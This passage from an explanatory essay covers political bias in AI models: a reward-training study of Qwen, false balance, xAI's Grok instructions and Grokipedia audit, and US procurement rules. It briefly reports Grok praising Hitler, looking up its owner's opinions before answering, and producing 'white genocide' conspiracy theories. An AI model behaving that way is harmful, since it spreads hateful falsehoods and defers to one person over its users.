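For half of the prompts, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write one left-leaning and one right-leaning reply on each topic. Gemini then placed each of Qwen's replies on a scale between the two, and those at the midpoint earned the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced reply that avoided the question earned little. For the other half of the prompts, the reward depended only on how fully Qwen answered. The model would have learned to hedge on everything if trained on tone alone, and to argue for whatever the user wanted if trained on helpfulness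 alone.

The researchers then used a different model, GPT-5.5, to judge the results.

| Model | Consistency of tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 21% | 52% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 62% | 95% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models | 47% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with written instructions to be even-handed | 51% | 52% |

Written instructions made Claude more consistent but less helpful by about the same amount. Training made Qwen both more consistent and more helpful, and its score on Anthropic's even-handedness test rose from 82% to 98%. Qwen's policy preferences also moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale that puts Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez at −11.6 and Donald Trump at +9.7.

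The fairness of the midpoint depends on the two replies that define it. If Gemini wrote a mild left-wing reply and an extreme right-wing one, the point halfway between them would be to the right of centre. Phan and colleagues checked the replies for this problem, but did not compare them with replies written by people.

Like the developers' own tests, the two scores do not measure accuracy. The researchers say their method narrows only the contested gap between left and right framings and keeps consensus positions. If so, it preserves a consensus whether it is sound or skewed. A developer who extended the method to factual answers and rewarded the midpoint between two parties' claims would correct some errors but introduce others wherever one party was right.

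### How false balance arises

False balance, a long-standing problem in journalism, means presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equally credible. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, examined coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it.

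Giving both sides equal space can mislead even readers who know how many experts hold each view. In experiments Derek Koehler published in 2016, everyone saw a full count of a panel's opinions, and some people also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing issues on which the experts agreed from those that divided them.

A model can pick up the same habit from a rule to cover both sides, or from raters who prefer answers that offend nobody. If a reader takes equal space to mean even odds, the reader's error grows with the strength of the evidence. The reader ends up 14 points too low on a claim that warrants 64% confidence, and 45 points too low on one that warrants 95%. The 45-point error is larger than the error from wrongly assuming that *b* is 0.5.

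OpenAI's rule of giving each view attention in proportion to its support avoids this if the model measures support by the evidence and not by the number of experts.

### Grok and Grokipedia

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tried to make a model less trusting of mainstream sources. In May 2025 it published the written instructions for its chatbot Grok, which told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. By July the instructions also told it to find sources representing all sides, to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported.

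xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims that month, after Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. The company blamed outdated instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, so the incident is weak evidence about the effects of distrusting experts. Users also found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI said that Grok, when asked what it thought, had looked for the views of the company or its owner, and changed the instructions. A model that trusts one authority less may end up relying on another, which in this case was a single person.

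Despite its instructions, Grok's answers in 2025 were much like those of its competitors. Manny Rayner, a researcher at the University of South Australia, asked Grok-4 and four other leading models to argue for or against each of ten polarising statements, or to decline. Dolan (2025), in *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding*, reports that all five reached the same conclusion on nine of the ten. Grok agreed that humans are warming the climate and that Trump is a chronic liar. According to Harrison, the American raters in the study by Westwood and colleagues thought only OpenAI's models leaned further left than xAI's.

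Rayner's statements included the claim that the Earth is 6,000 years old, which any model that follows the evidence should reject. He also prompted the models to focus on evidence. The result shows that Grok's sceptical instructions did not make it deny well-established science, but we can infer little from it about how Grok handles questions like immigration and welfare, where the evidence is mixed.

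Later versions of Grok differ more from other models. Phan and colleagues placed Grok 4.3 at +3.0 on their scale of policy preferences, to the right of GPT-5.5 at −8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 at −5.0. Anthropic had given Grok 4 a score of 96% on the test of even-handedness, but Phan and colleagues gave Grok 4.3 53%. A model can move closer to the political centre and still treat the two sides less equally. Policy preferences also depend on values, so the move does not show that Grok's factual answers became more or less accurate.

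xAI also used Grok to write Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia launched in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' assessments of each politician's party.

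Grokipedia was meant to correct for political skew, but the models rated 39% of its articles as biased, compared with 30% of Wikipedia's. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased. Grokipedia was more positive about politicians from economically right-wing parties and more negative about those from parties that support gay and lesbian equality. Wikipedia was somewhat more positive about the second group. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in the Grokipedia ratings and 6% in the Wikipedia ratings.

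The judges may favour Wikipedia, because developers have long used it as an example of good text and training may have led models to rate its style as neutral. Vlahos and colleagues also took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy. Removing the definition left 86% of the ratings unchanged in a sample, but it would not remove any preference the models acquired in training. The researchers did not compare the models' ratings with human ratings. The judges also differed greatly in strictness, with Claude rating only 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%.

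The audit measured how favourably the articles portray politicians, not whether they are accurate. Vlahos and colleagues summarise studies of an older version of Grokipedia, which found that its citations were of lower quality than Wikipedia's, especially on controversial subjects. If that is still true, xAI reduced its reliance on one set of sources partly by using worse ones. Other companies' chatbots have already cited Grokipedia, so its errors may spread through retrieval.

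### The US government's two demands

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, set out in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

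Read literally, the principles are compatible, because a true statement is not a dogma. But they can conflict when a sound finding suits one side. Researchers have repeatedly sent employers matched job applications and found that those with distinctively black names receive fewer replies. A truthful model has to report this. But the order lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts it associates with DEI, so an official might regard the same answer as ideological, particularly if the model used one of those phrases. A developer could reduce the risk by having the model describe the experiments without using those phrases. If the official expected the model to present equally strong evidence on the other side, though, it could comply only by misrepresenting the research.

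If the consensus is skewed, truthfulness and non-partisanship require the same correction. Suppose professional bodies claim that unconscious bias training makes people treat others more fairly, while good trials show no lasting change in behaviour. A model that reports the trials is more truthful and less partisan than one that repeats the claim. When nobody can tell whether a consensus is sound, the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is consistent with both principles, but someone still has to decide that the information is incomplete.

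The order leaves that decision largely to vendors and officials. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is White House budget director Russell Vought's guidance to agencies on applying the order. Agencies must put both principles into new contracts, obtain basic documents about each model, and give users a way to report violations. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, and for scores on honesty and accuracy. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

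The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, wrote several drafts of its contract terms in 2026. The law firm Jenner & Block notes that a March draft named DEI as an example of dogma and a June draft did not. According to another law firm, Venable (2026), the June draft barred contractors from embedding ideological judgments through the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval or written instructions. That wording could also have affected attempts to correct a skew, since a developer who adds conservative sources for balance is choosing data for political reasons.

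The final terms, mandatory from 19 October, are looser. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and that the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody knows exactly what that phrase covers.

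The Pentagon issued its own guidance the same month, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice that a model's output may break the rules.

Under Trump's order, a vendor that loses a contract for breaking the rules must pay the cost of removing its model. A company could therefore lose money if its model states an unwelcome truth, but rarely if the model is vague. Uneven enforcement would increase the pressure to be vague. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, complains that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies need to revise existing contracts only where practicable. Her advocacy group and others told the government that Grok broke the order by producing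 conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, yet agencies kept using it. They are critics of the administration, but an independent test that asked every vendor's model the same questions could show whether the complaint is fair.

### Applying the same rule to other experts

A remedy is impartial only if it applies equally to experts with the opposite politics or interests. xAI's instruction that Grok distrust the media fails this test unless Grok treats statements from companies, politicians and its own owner with similar suspicion.

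A developer has to define the rule for discounting expert conclusions before seeing its results, because someone who chose the rule afterward could get whichever answer they preferred. In finance, for example, published research leans right by Ringgenberg and colleagues' measure, although finance professors at leading universities lean left. A finding against financial regulation would therefore keep its full weight under a rule that discounts conclusions that suit the professors' politics, but lose weight under one that discounts conclusions that match the usual lean of the research.

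Who pays for research can affect its conclusions more than the researchers' politics do. Scientists at energy companies now donate mostly to Democrats, but a conclusion that drilling does not contaminate groundwater would suit their employers. There is better evidence for an effect of funding in drug research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, reviewed research comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. Companies may test more promising products, which would explain part of the difference.

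By contrast, the replication study of psychology found that liberal findings held up about as often as conservative ones, although it could have missed a modest skew. On this evidence, a developer who judged drug companies and psychologists alike by their measured records would discount the companies' conclusions more than the psychologists' liberal ones. Those discounts should change if better replication studies show a political skew.

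A developer could test a model for impartiality with invented groups of experts who have opposing interests. In one version, oil-industry geologists agree that a drilling method is safe, and in the other, geologists funded by an environmental charity agree that it is dangerous. The number of experts, the methods and the strength of the data are the same in both. If the model's confidence falls from 95% to 64% for the industry's geologists but stays at 95% for the charity's, its discount for self-interest favours one side. To justify keeping that difference, the developer would need evidence that industry funding distorts such research more than charitable funding does.
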